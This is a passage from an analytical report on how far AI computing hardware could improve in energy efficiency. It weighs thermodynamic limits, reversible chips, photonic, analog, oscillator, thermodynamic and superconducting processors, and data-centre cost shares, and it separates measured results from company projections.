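One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought notes that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses eight bits. With a small allowance for intermediate steps, each operation needs about ten erasures, which sets a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

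Ten erasures is close to the theoretical minimum for a single multiplication. Hänninen and colleagues cite a minimum of five for 4-bit numbers, and it grows in proportion to their length, so it would be about ten for 8-bit numbers. Real multipliers erase far more, because each of their gates discards information. A standard 4-bit multiplier has about 140 gates that lose up to two bits each, for a total of 280. That number grows with the square of the length, so an 8-bit multiplier would erase about 1,100 bits. (Two bits per gate is on the high side. For random inputs the loss is about 1.2.)

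A bit also needs more than the minimum energy to be reliable, because random heat would otherwise flip it too often. Ho and colleagues estimate that it needs 10 to 100 times the minimum. These two corrections explain most of the difference between Forethought's estimates and theirs.

| Assumptions, 8-bit numbers | Limit, FLOP per joule | Room left from 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3,000,000-fold |
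| 1,100 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 27,000-fold |
| 1,100 erasures at 30 times the Landauer limit | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 900-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, including wires | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120-fold |

So Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would require new switches and wires that lose almost no energy, and multipliers that discard about a hundredth as much information as standard ones. Hänninen and colleagues knew of no published design for such a multiplier.

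Physics would allow even fewer than ten erasures per operation. The minimum energy for a computation depends on how much information is lost between its start and end, not on the number of operations in between. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) calculates this minimum for a model with a single weight. Multiplying a number by a known weight loses almost no information, because dividing by the weight recovers the number, so the minimum is close to zero. Multiplying a list of 10,000 8-bit numbers by a table with 10,000 rows and columns takes 200 million operations, but a computer that then erases the whole list has erased only 80,000 bits, or 0.0004 per operation. It could get near the minimum energy only if it also avoided erasing anything along the way. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) adds that the limit does not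 directly constrain analog circuits, which compute with continuous quantities, and that their minimum energy use comes from memory.

Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit but saves no energy overall. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches at an estimated five times the limit. It works at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin, where the limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature. Adding the original joule brings the total to 75, which cancels the gain. Real refrigerators need more work than this. The device still compares well with today's chips, which use around a million times the Landauer limit for each switch, but its advantage is much smaller once refrigeration is counted.

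### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased anything would not be subject to the Landauer limit. Ordinary addition erases information because the answer 4 could have come from 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. If the computer keeps one of the two inputs next to the sum, it can recover the other by subtraction, so no information is lost. Reversible logic uses only steps that can be undone in this way.

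The extra numbers accumulate, and Rolf Landauer, the IBM physicist who discovered the limit, thought they would fill the memory and make the idea useless, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns all the intermediate numbers to their starting values without erasing them. This doubles the running time, but Bennett showed in 1989 that a little more memory could save much of that time.

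Reversible logic saves nothing on a normal chip, because a CMOS gate loses its electrical energy whether or not it erases a bit. Charging a wire or gate from a fixed supply wastes half of CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage, however slowly the input changes. Engineers can avoid most of this by raising the supply voltage gradually, a method known as adiabatic charging. The voltage difference across each transistor then stays small, and the loss is

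(RC ÷ T) × CV²

where R is the resistance and T is the time the voltage takes to rise. If T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of what an ordinary circuit wastes. Lowering the voltage again returns most of the charge to the supply.

Adiabatic circuits and reversible logic depend on each other. Thornton (2026) points out in *RENESIS* that an adiabatic circuit that erases a bit has no path to return the charge, so it loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic is therefore useful long before chips approach that limit.

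It has several costs:

- Halving the loss takes about twice as long. A circuit can't gain by slowing down forever, because it leaks for longer in each cycle.
- Most designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors.
- The chip needs two, four or eight supply voltages that rise and fall in turn. Unless the circuit that generates them is itself very efficient, it wastes the energy that the logic saves.
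- Engineers still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, for lack of good design software.

Thornton does not expect general-purpose processors to use the method. He thinks it suits repetitive arithmetic, including the kind AI chips do, with conventional circuits controlling it.

### What reversible test chips have shown

The multiplier by Hänninen and colleagues can run in either ordinary or reversible mode, and the power saved in reversible mode depends on speed. In simulations, reversible mode used nearly 100 times less power at up to 1 MHz, but the difference shrank quickly above 20 to 30 MHz. The design used very old technology, with features 2 micrometres wide, and the team expected a 20 nm version to keep an advantage up to several gigahertz. Each multiplication in reversible mode takes 11 steps forwards and 11 back, and the circuit can't begin another until it has finished them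 all.

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic chips, and that many of the chips worked as expected but none led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between one cycle and the next. A reversible chip moves about as much power in and out of its circuits as a conventional chip consumes, so even small losses in the coils add up. He proposes superconducting inductors, which work only when very cold. One layer of these would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds.

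The best result so far came in August 2025, when the Ice River chip from Vaire Computing, a London company, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Vaire scientist Michael Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder at 500 MHz. If that factor is a regular circuit's energy use divided by that of Vaire's circuit, the saving is 29%, consistent with the reported 30%.

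Vaire's 30% saving is about what one new TSMC node provides, and was achieved on a simple circuit. The chip has only shift registers and adders, and Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately left these unoptimised while it worked on the power supply. Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that such chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, but nothing built so far comes close to that. DeBenedictis, who does not work for Vaire, told Science News that the company was "much closer" to a useful chip than anyone before it but had a challenge ahead.

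### Why an energy limit is not a price limit

Reversible chips would have to run slowly to save much energy, so their owners would need more of them. Earley and Frank see AI as a good use because its calculations can be spread over many chips. But electricity costs far less than the chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose a reversible version cost the same, ran at half the speed and used half the energy per operation. Two of them would do the work of one H100 for $60,000 in hardware and $1,500 in electricity, 86% more in total. Reversible computing would make more financial sense if chips became much cheaper, or if progress slowed so much that owners kept them for decades.

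We can't infer much about operations per dollar from a limit on operations per joule, because electricity is a small part of the cost. With the inputs used earlier for a GB300, 10¹⁸ operations at 16 bits cost 69 cents, including less than 6 cents for electricity. At the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, the electricity would cost about 0.008 cents. The total price could therefore fall nearly 9,000-fold before it reached that floor, which would take more than 20 years even if operations per dollar grew 49% a year. Efficiency could still affect the price indirectly, because a chip that gives off less heat per operation can do more work before it gets too hot.

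The energy limit would begin to affect the price if hardware became much cheaper but no more efficient. If the GB300 and its rack cost a tenth as much, electricity would make up 47% of the cost of compute. Even free chips would then only about halve the price, and any further fall would have to come from cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

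## What has been shown with light, analog memory and other physical effects

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers. For each output, the processor multiplies every input by its own weight and adds up the products:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A digital chip needs hundreds or thousands of transistors for each multiplication. Some new processors get the same result from a physical process, such as dimming a beam of light or passing a current through a resistor. Others skip multiplication and let a physical system settle into a state that represents the answer.

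Companies often quote only the energy used by the multiplying part, leaving out memory, converters and control circuits. A complete system has to compete with a data center full of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which performs about 1.6 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits, 7 trillion at 8 bits and 14 trillion at 4 bits, counting the energy for cooling and networking.

### How light multiplies

A typical photonic processor works in four steps:

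1. A converter turns each input number into a voltage, and a modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a beam.
2. Each beam passes through an element that lets through a share of the light equal to the weight. A beam of brightness 0.5 that meets a weight of 0.4 comes out at 0.2.
3. A detector collects all the beams that belong to one output. Its current is proportional to the total light, so it gives the sum.
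4. A second converter turns the current back into a digital number.

Brightness can't be negative, so many designs send positive and negative values along separate paths and subtract the results. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a design that instead encodes each pair of signed numbers as phase shifts, which are small delays of the light wave, and compares the light at two detectors to get the product. Both numbers can change at every step. Language models need this because attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, multiplies two tables that both depend on the text.

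Optical multiplication uses very little energy, but the converters use a lot. An array with N rows and N columns performs N² multiplications and needs about 2N conversions, or about N/2 multiplications per conversion. That ratio is 64 for a 128 by 128 array and 256 for a 512 by 512 array, which is why designers want large arrays.

Higher precision also takes much more light. Photons arrive at random moments, so if a detector receives n photons on average, the count fluctuates by about √n, a relative error of 1/√n. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the error, which takes four times as much light, so going from 4 bits to 8 takes 256 times as much. The shift of AI models to numbers with fewer bits therefore helps photonic processors more than digital ones.

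### Lightmatter's processor

The US company Lightmatter has published the strongest evidence that a processor can run ordinary AI models using light. Its processor, described in *Nature* in April 2025, combines four optical arrays of 128 by 128 elements with electronic control chips in one package (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). It ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a DeepMind algorithm that plays Atari games. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the models approached the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic without being retrained for the new hardware.

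To get this accuracy, the processor divides numbers into blocks and gives each block a scale factor based on its largest number, so the optical array has to represent only a narrow range. The processor also amplifies each output before converting it to digital form. A sum of 128 products can be 128 times as large as one product, so recording it exactly takes seven extra bits, and a converter with a fixed number of bits would lose the least significant ones. Amplifying the signal eightfold, for example, recovers three of those bits, but an unusually large sum may then exceed the converter's range. Dedicated circuits also keep about a million temperature-sensitive optical parts stable.

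The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That comes to

65.5 ÷ 79.6 = 0.82 trillion operations per joule

which is about 60% of what Nvidia's H100 achieves at 16 bits and half of what a Rubin site achieves. The comparison is generous to Lightmatter. Numbers that share a scale factor are simpler than the 16-bit numbers a GPU handles, and the figure leaves out the two conventional Intel processors in each of its servers.

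The photonic processor also needs far more silicon than an H100 for the same speed. Each of its four optical arrays measures 14 by 25 mm, so together they cover about 1,400 square millimetres. An H100 performs 15 times as many operations per second on about 800 square millimetres, or roughly 26 times as many for the same area. Optical parts don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so their wafers can cost less. A 5 nm wafer costs $16,000, while 90 nm wafers reportedly cost $2,000 in 2004. Even at $2,000 per optical wafer, the silicon for each operation would cost about three times as much as the H100's.

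Larger arrays could improve both figures. Members of the team told Dumé that the design could grow to 512 by 512 elements on one chip, which would perform 16 times as many multiplications with four times as many conversions. If the converters used nearly all the power, efficiency would rise about fourfold, to twice that of a Rubin site at 16 bits. The real gain would be smaller, because the larger array would also need more circuits to stabilise its optical parts.

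*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that Lightmatter's recent products are overwhelmingly for connecting chips with light. One of them, the Passage M1000, carries 114 trillion bits per second in and out of a chip package. Light may therefore first lower the price of compute by moving data between conventional processors, which would support the design-gains view.

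### Q.ANT and Neurophos

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, makes its optical circuits from lithium niobate, a crystal that changes how fast light travels through it when a voltage is applied. In March 2026 it installed its second-generation processors at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, which is testing them alongside conventional chips. Photonics Online's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026), a company news release, gives these results:

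- more than 50 times the throughput in multiplying tables of numbers
- 25 times the speed on ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network
- a sixth of the energy on typical workloads

All three compare the processor with Q.ANT's own first generation. The release also mentions that photonic computing could use up to 90 times less power per workload. It gives no speed in operations per second and no measurement against a GPU on the same task, so the processor cannot be compared with conventional chips.

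In June, Q.ANT (2026) ran two larger programs on the same generation of hardware: a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in repeated steps, and TiRex, a commercial model that predicts time series. The company says its hardware targets 30 times the energy efficiency of classical processors "at the photonic circuit level". That target excludes the converters and electronics around the optical circuit, and Lightmatter's design needs a lot of these. The demonstrations show that the processor can handle several kinds of model, but they are weaker evidence of its efficiency.

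Neurophos, a company in Austin, Texas, is trying to make the optical parts much smaller. In Lightmatter's processor, each array element and its circuits take up a square about 0.15 mm on a side. Neurophos plans to fit many more elements in the same area by using a metasurface, a flat layer of tunable structures smaller than the wavelength of light. An optical system projects the inputs onto the surface, which changes the light according to the weights and reflects it back. XPU.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026) explains that folding the light's path this way puts inputs and outputs in the same plane, so the optics can sit on top of a chip.

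Neurophos says these structures are also insensitive to temperature, which would remove one of Lightmatter's main difficulties. The package still needs two other chips, one to handle the light and a digital one with memory and circuits for the steps that aren't multiplications, according to Yole Group's *Can metamaterials revolutionize optical computing*. Neurophos raised $110 million in its latest round and expects its first commercial systems in 2028. It has withheld details of the metasurface, and its performance figures are projections.

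### Optical computers that settle, and one that learns

Lightelligence, another photonics company, has built a processor called PACE that encodes 64 inputs as light or dark and sends them through a 64-by-64 array of weights. Electronics compare each sum with a threshold to make 64 new inputs, and the cycle repeats until the values stop changing. Dumé reports that PACE solves an optimisation problem called an Ising model in five nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. That ratio implies a GPU time of 2.5 microseconds, which is roughly how long a GPU takes to start any program. The result is therefore weak evidence about speed on large calculations, where the starting time hardly matters.

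In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues describe a Microsoft machine that works in a similar loop but keeps the signal analog throughout, so it avoids converting between analog and digital at every pass. It has classified small images and solved optimisation problems. The team projects that a larger version could be over 100 times as efficient as a GPU. The method suits models that repeat one calculation until the answer stops changing, which current large language models don't do.

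All these systems run models that were already trained, but Bandyopadhyay, Englund and colleagues at MIT trained a network on the photonic chip itself. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes their chip, which performs both the multiplications and the nonlinear steps between them. SciTechDaily reported that the chip was more than 96% accurate in training tests and more than 92% accurate in use.

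The network had three layers of six neurons each, and its training method, which makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the output, would be hard to extend to a large model. Each trial gives useful information about every weight when there are a hundred or so, but almost none when there are billions. Ordinary training avoids this problem with the backward pass, which finds the right change for each weight. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) presents an optical core that supports this calculation on the device, which is the more promising route to training with light.

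### Multiplying inside memory

Analog in-memory computing stores the weights in the circuit that does the multiplying, so the processor never has to fetch them. This reduces data movement, which Dettmers considers the main obstacle to faster chips.

The usual design is a grid of wires with a small memory cell at every crossing. Each cell has an adjustable conductance G, which stands for a weight. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, a cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on the shared wire:

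I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

One step therefore multiplies the whole table by the list of inputs. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with two cells and subtract one current from the other. As with light, converters at the edges translate between digital numbers and analog signals.

IBM has the best-known result on a realistic task. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes a 14 nm chip with 35 million phase-change memory cells, which use a material whose conductance depends on how much of it is crystalline. Five of these chips held the 45 million weights of a standard speech-recognition network and came close to its accuracy in software. The chip reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule.

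That figure was far ahead of GPUs in 2023, but it now falls between those for a Rubin site at 8-bit and 4-bit precision. It also covers only the chip, while the Rubin figures cover the whole site. IBM used an older manufacturing process, so a new version would do better. But conventional chips have caught up while the analog chip remained a prototype, as silicon did with earlier rivals.

Size is the greater problem for large models, because every weight needs its own cells. With as many weights per chip as in IBM's experiment, DeepSeek-V3's 685 billion weights would occupy about 76,000 chips. At 8 bits each, the same weights fit into the memory of three GB300s. Most of the analog chips would also be idle at any moment, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token.

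Phase-change cells also drift, meaning their conductance slowly changes after programming. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes a 40 nm chip that uses this drift. Cai, Tao and colleagues built it for networks that simulate smooth changes over time, such as the folding of a surface into the shape of the brain's cortex. They set out to use the drift in place of a slow digital search for the right time step. This is a clever use of drift for one task, but a language model needs its weights to stay constant.

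### More precise analog circuits

Analog circuits usually achieve only a few bits of precision. A team at Peking University got around this by correcting its own errors. Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, solved equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a table of numbers and x is the unknown list. The circuit works as follows:

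1. One analog array produces a rough solution x in a single step.
2. Other arrays multiply A by x, splitting the numbers into short pieces so that the combined result is precise, and the system finds the remaining error, b − Ax.
3. The first array solves for the correction that would remove this error, and the system adds it to x.
4. The cycle repeats, with each round adding a few correct bits.

Each memory cell could hold only 3 bits, but the team inverted 16-by-16 matrices to 24-bit precision, about the same as 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They estimate that the method could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors at the same precision.

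The precision was measured, but the comparison with digital processors is an estimate. The comparison also applies to solving equations, which is useful for separating radio signals in mobile networks but makes up little of the work in training a language model. The method gains most where a digital processor would need many steps to reach the solution, and this advantage doesn't extend to plain multiplication.

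EnCharge AI, a company that grew out of research at Princeton, uses capacitors instead of adjustable resistors. Each weight bit is stored in ordinary on-chip memory, and a circuit charges a small capacitor only if the weight bit and an input bit are both 1. The circuit then connects all the capacitors in a column, and their shared voltage is proportional to the number that were charged. For numbers with more than one bit, the chip repeats this for each pair of bit positions and combines the counts digitally. A capacitor's value depends on its shape, which factories control well, so the sums are more accurate than those from resistors.

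EnCharge announced its first product, the EN100, in 2025. The chip is designed for running models on personal computers, and existing factories can make it. The company's specifications give the laptop version a peak of over 200 trillion operations per second on 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per joule. That would be three and a half times the efficiency of a Rubin site at 8 bits.

Training is harder for devices that store weights as conductances. A resistor grid can do the backward pass, because applying voltages to the columns and reading the rows multiplies by the same table with its rows and columns swapped. But training also changes each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times. A cell with 16 levels can't change by less than about 6% of its range, so most of these updates would be lost. Engineers can keep an exact digital copy of the weights and rewrite the cells from it occasionally,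 but this brings back the memory traffic the design was meant to avoid, and many kinds of cell wear out with repeated writing.

### Computing with oscillators

An oscillator's phase is its position in its repeating cycle. Connected oscillators pull on one another's phases, much as metronomes on the same table fall into step. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) uses a standard equation for this:

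dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural frequency, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. A positive K draws the two phases together, and a negative K pushes them apart. The K values serve as weights.

In the simplest case, all the oscillators have the same natural frequency and each pair pulls equally in both directions. Their motion then always lowers the quantity

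E = −½ Σ Kᵢⱼ cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)

until it can't fall any further nearby. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026), a review, points out that many computing tasks amount to finding the lowest value of such an energy function. An engineer who chooses K so that low energies correspond to good answers can leave the search to the physics.

Un-0 uses oscillators to generate images. Most of the oscillators start at random phases, while a small control group starts in a pattern that stands for a category, such as "volcano". The control group shifts the phases of the others into a new pattern. After a fixed time, the system reads all the phases, and a separate neural network, the decoder, turns them into pixels.

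Deutscher reports that the six versions range from 1,024 to 16,384 oscillators. Researchers score image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower score means a closer match. Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* gives scores of 8.41 with 6,656 oscillators and 6.74 with 16,384, for 64-by-64-pixel images.

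The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* compares Un-0's results to those of state-of-the-art generators such as Stable Diffusion, a stronger claim than the company makes. The company says Un-0 matches the results leading methods had when they were first published, and that conventional generators are still better.

Un-0's oscillators exist only in software, and Unconventional AI trained and ran it on conventional chips. When it released Un-0, the company had no oscillator chip and gave no date for one. It aims to cut energy use a thousandfold.

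### What an oscillator chip might use

Wang (2026), in *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, makes a more concrete estimate. Wang's co-author, Sara Achour, is also one of the founders of Unconventional AI. They start from an existing 28 nm chip with 1,440 oscillators, which draws 460 milliwatts. Its measurements imply about 113 microwatts for each oscillator and 23 for each connection. A network for small images of handwritten digits would have 56 × 56 = 3,136 oscillators with 24 connections each. With 10% extra for wiring, that gives

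3,136 × (113.3 + 23 × 24 × 1.1) microwatts ≈ 2.3 watts

The network would take 1,000 cycles at 100 MHz, or 10 microseconds, so each image would use 23 microjoules. Estimates for digital image generators run from 7 to 79 millijoules, at least 300 times as much.

Most of the energy saving depends on having few connections. If every oscillator were connected to every other, the energy would rise to 2.5 millijoules, and the smallest saving would fall from 300-fold to less than threefold. Extra connections also leave room for fewer oscillators. Of two 65 nm chips of the same size, one with connections only between neighbours held 560 oscillators, while one with connections between all pairs held 30.

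Un-0 has connections between all pairs. With 16,384 oscillators, that makes about 268 million, and at Wang's figures they would draw

268 million × 23 microwatts × 1.1 ≈ 6,800 watts

or more than three times as much as a GB300 with its share of the rack. If the chip also took 10 microseconds per image, it would use 68 millijoules, which is enough for an H100 to perform about 95 billion operations. A thousandfold saving would require the comparable digital model to need 95 trillion operations for one small image. Unconventional AI could use newer manufacturing or leave out most of the connections, but it has yet to show that Un-0 works as well with far fewer.

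Wang's simulations suggest that sparse networks can still be useful. With 4-bit connection strengths and some noise, the network scored an FID of 29.1 on handwritten digits, against 27.6 without these limits (lower is better). More noise made the images much worse. The best version let two oscillators pull on each other with different strengths, so the network could do more than move toward lower values of an energy function. All training took place on a digital computer that simulated the oscillators.

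### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic computers use the random fluctuations that ordinary circuits are designed to suppress. Extropic, an American company, builds them from p-bits, circuits that jump at random between −1 and +1. A voltage on each p-bit sets the fraction of time it spends at +1.

The network multiplies by adding currents. Each neighbour sends a p-bit a current of strength J, in a direction that depends on whether the neighbour is at −1 or +1. The total sets the voltage and therefore the odds:

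P(xᵢ = +1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ)))

Here h is a fixed bias and β sets how strongly the currents affect the odds. As the p-bits keep updating, the network visits low-energy patterns most often. Training adjusts J and h so that these patterns look like the data. To make an image, the system passes random bits through a chain of these networks, each of which removes some noise.

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, estimate that Extropic's design could match a GPU on a simple image task with about 10,000 times less energy. They built and measured the random-bit circuit, which produces a fresh bit roughly every 100 nanoseconds. They simulated the rest on GPUs and estimated its energy with a formula:

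energy per image = steps × updates per step × p-bits × energy per update

Multiplying 8 steps by 250 updates, a grid of 70 by 70 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per update gives about 20 billionths of a joule. The GPU figure favours the GPU, because it divides the number of operations by the manufacturer's peak efficiency.

The weak point is the task, which uses only tiny black-and-white pictures of clothing. For small colour photographs, the team added a conventional neural network to translate between pixels and p-bits. The combined system matched a standard image generator while using a neural network about a tenth of the size. That is a useful reduction, but the neural network still has to run on a digital chip, so the total energy saving can't exceed about tenfold, however little energy the p-bits use. Jelinčič and colleagues expect the best systems to combine both kinds of hardware.

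Wang reproduced Extropic's model on greyscale images and got FIDs (lower is better) of 107.8 for digits and 112.8 for clothing, compared with 27.6 and 80.8 for the oscillator network. Wang works on a competing method, but the test used Extropic's published code and about the same number of parameters.

Extropic has since turned to language models. Its *Z1T* (September 2026) presents transformer-like models for the company's Z1 chip and claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. Z1 would share the work with conventional processors. The models have to be sparse because each of Z1's p-bits has 16 adjustable connections, whereas a standard transformer connects every input of a layer to every output.

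Z1T gets ordinary numbers out of p-bits by averaging many random readings, and the error falls only with the square root of the number of readings. Over a range from −1 to +1, a step of 4-bit precision is 0.125, which takes about 64 independent readings. At 8 bits the step is 0.0078, which takes about 16,000. The method therefore depends even more than photonics does on numbers with very few bits. Extropic (2026) reports that it signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce in July for $75 million to expand production.

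Normal Computing, another start-up, has used noise for linear algebra. It connects several circuits so that their energy is ½xᵀAx, where x is the list of their voltages and A is a table of numbers set by the connections. Heat makes the voltages fluctuate, and their covariances, which measure how they vary together, form a table proportional to the inverse of A. Measuring the fluctuations for long enough therefore gives the inverse without a step-by-step calculation. Melanson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (2025) with eight circuits on a board, enough for an 8-by-8 table. In August 2025 the company announced that it had finished designing its first chip.

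Stephen Whitelam and Corneel Casert of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have made the largest claim in the field. Tom's Hardware's *Thermodynamic computing could slash energy use of AI image generation* reports that thermodynamic hardware could make images with a ten-billionth of the energy today's tools use. Its proponents call the technology rudimentary. The estimate describes what physics might allow for a simple task and leaves out the circuits that would load a model and read out the result.

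### Superconducting logic

Superconducting computers replace the transistor with the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. The junction carries a small current with no resistance. If the current exceeds a critical value, the junction briefly produces a voltage pulse and then recovers. The pulse always has the same area, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds, so its presence or absence can represent a 1 or a 0. At a typical critical current of 0.1 milliamps, one pulse takes about

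10⁻⁴ × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

Logic gates combine pulses, and the combined pulses determine whether the current through the next junction exceeds its critical value. Designers build multiplication circuits from these gates, as they do in a digital chip, so they can make the results as precise as they want.

A switch in today's chips uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, about 14,000 times as much as the pulse. Refrigeration cancels most of this advantage, because in practice large refrigerators need several hundred joules of work to remove each joule of heat at 4 kelvin. If they need 400 joules, the advantage falls to about 35-fold.

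Some junction circuits switch gradually, on the same principle as adiabatic charging in reversible chips. Ayala and colleagues (2021) used such circuits in *MANA*, a 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 junctions, each using about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. They estimated that the technology would be about 80 times as energy-efficient as 7 nm transistors after counting the energy used for cooling.

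Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 17 million times as many switches as MANA. Superconducting circuits are also much larger than transistors, and engineers have no dense memory that works at the temperature they need. An AI system would have to load its weights from warmer memory through wires that also conduct heat. Imec has designed a superconducting processor for AI and made wires, junctions and capacitors for it, but these are components rather than a machine that runs a model.

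### Which results are measurements

The table separates what each group has measured from what it has simulated or projected. None of these devices has trained a large model.

| Device | Measured on hardware | Simulated or estimated | Company target | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | ResNet, BERT and Atari; 0.8 trillion 16-bit operations per joule | – | 512-by-512 arrays | runs models only |
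| Q.ANT | ResNet-18, a diffusion model and TiRex; a sixth of the energy of its first generation | – | 30 times the efficiency, optical circuit only | runs models only |
| Neurophos | – | – | commercial systems in 2028 | not shown |
| MIT photonic chip | over 92% accuracy on a small task | – | – | trained a tiny network |
| IBM | speech recognition; 12.4 trillion operations per joule, chip only | – | – | runs models only |
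| Peking University | 16-by-16 equations at 24 bits | 100 times the efficiency | – | solves equations |
| EnCharge | – | – | 24 trillion operations per joule | runs models only |
| Unconventional AI | – | images of 64 by 64 pixels | 1,000 times less energy | digital training, then runs models |
| Extropic | random-bit circuit | 10,000 times less energy on tiny images | over 100 times the efficiency on transformer-like models | could supply random samples for training its own kind of model |
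| Normal Computing | 8-by-8 table inverted | – | – | not shown |
| Superconducting logic | 4-bit processor | 80 times the efficiency, with cooling | – | digital logic could train, but circuits are far too small |

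## Whether a more efficient device would make training cheaper

A developer pays for a whole data centre, and the circuits that do the arithmetic are only a small part of it. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that improving one part can do for the whole. Amdahl applied it to running time, but it works for cost too. If a part makes up a share f of the cost and becomes s times cheaper, the whole becomes

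1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

times cheaper. If arithmetic is 40% of the cost and a new device makes it 100 times cheaper, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7 times cheaper. Free arithmetic would hardly improve on that.

### What the money buys

The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a rack of 72 GB200 chips at $5.9 million, including its share of the data centre, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The table combines Bernstein's figures with those in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which covers the GPU inside the GB200.

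| Part | Cost per rack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips, which do the arithmetic | $65,000 | 1% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $209,000 | 4% |
| Packaging, failed packages and other GPU parts | $187,000 | 3% |
| Rest of the GPUs' price, mostly Nvidia's gross profit | $1,840,000 | 31% |
| Networking | $767,000 | 13% |
| CPUs, storage and other computing hardware | $332,000 | 6% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $2,500,000 | 42% |

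A new device that replaced the logic chips for free would therefore lower the total by about 1%. The GPUs as a whole make up 39%, close to the share in the first example, but most of that is Nvidia's profit. Buyers can already avoid some of that profit with ordinary silicon. Bernstein calculates that the same money buys nearly 19% more racks if they use custom chips sold at lower margins.

Optical and analog processors also need memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14%.

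A device that used less energy would also need less power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. The inputs that Epoch AI lists imply about 7% for electricity and 21% for the building with its power and cooling equipment. GPUs draw about 41% of a site's peak power, so GPUs that used no power at all would save roughly

0.41 × (7% + 21%) ≈ 11%

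of the yearly cost.

Efficiency is worth more than this where power is scarce. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity cost the owner $441 million, while opening a year late cost $543 million. An efficient processor could let some owners avoid that delay, because they could do more work with the power they already have, but they would still have to buy the processors.

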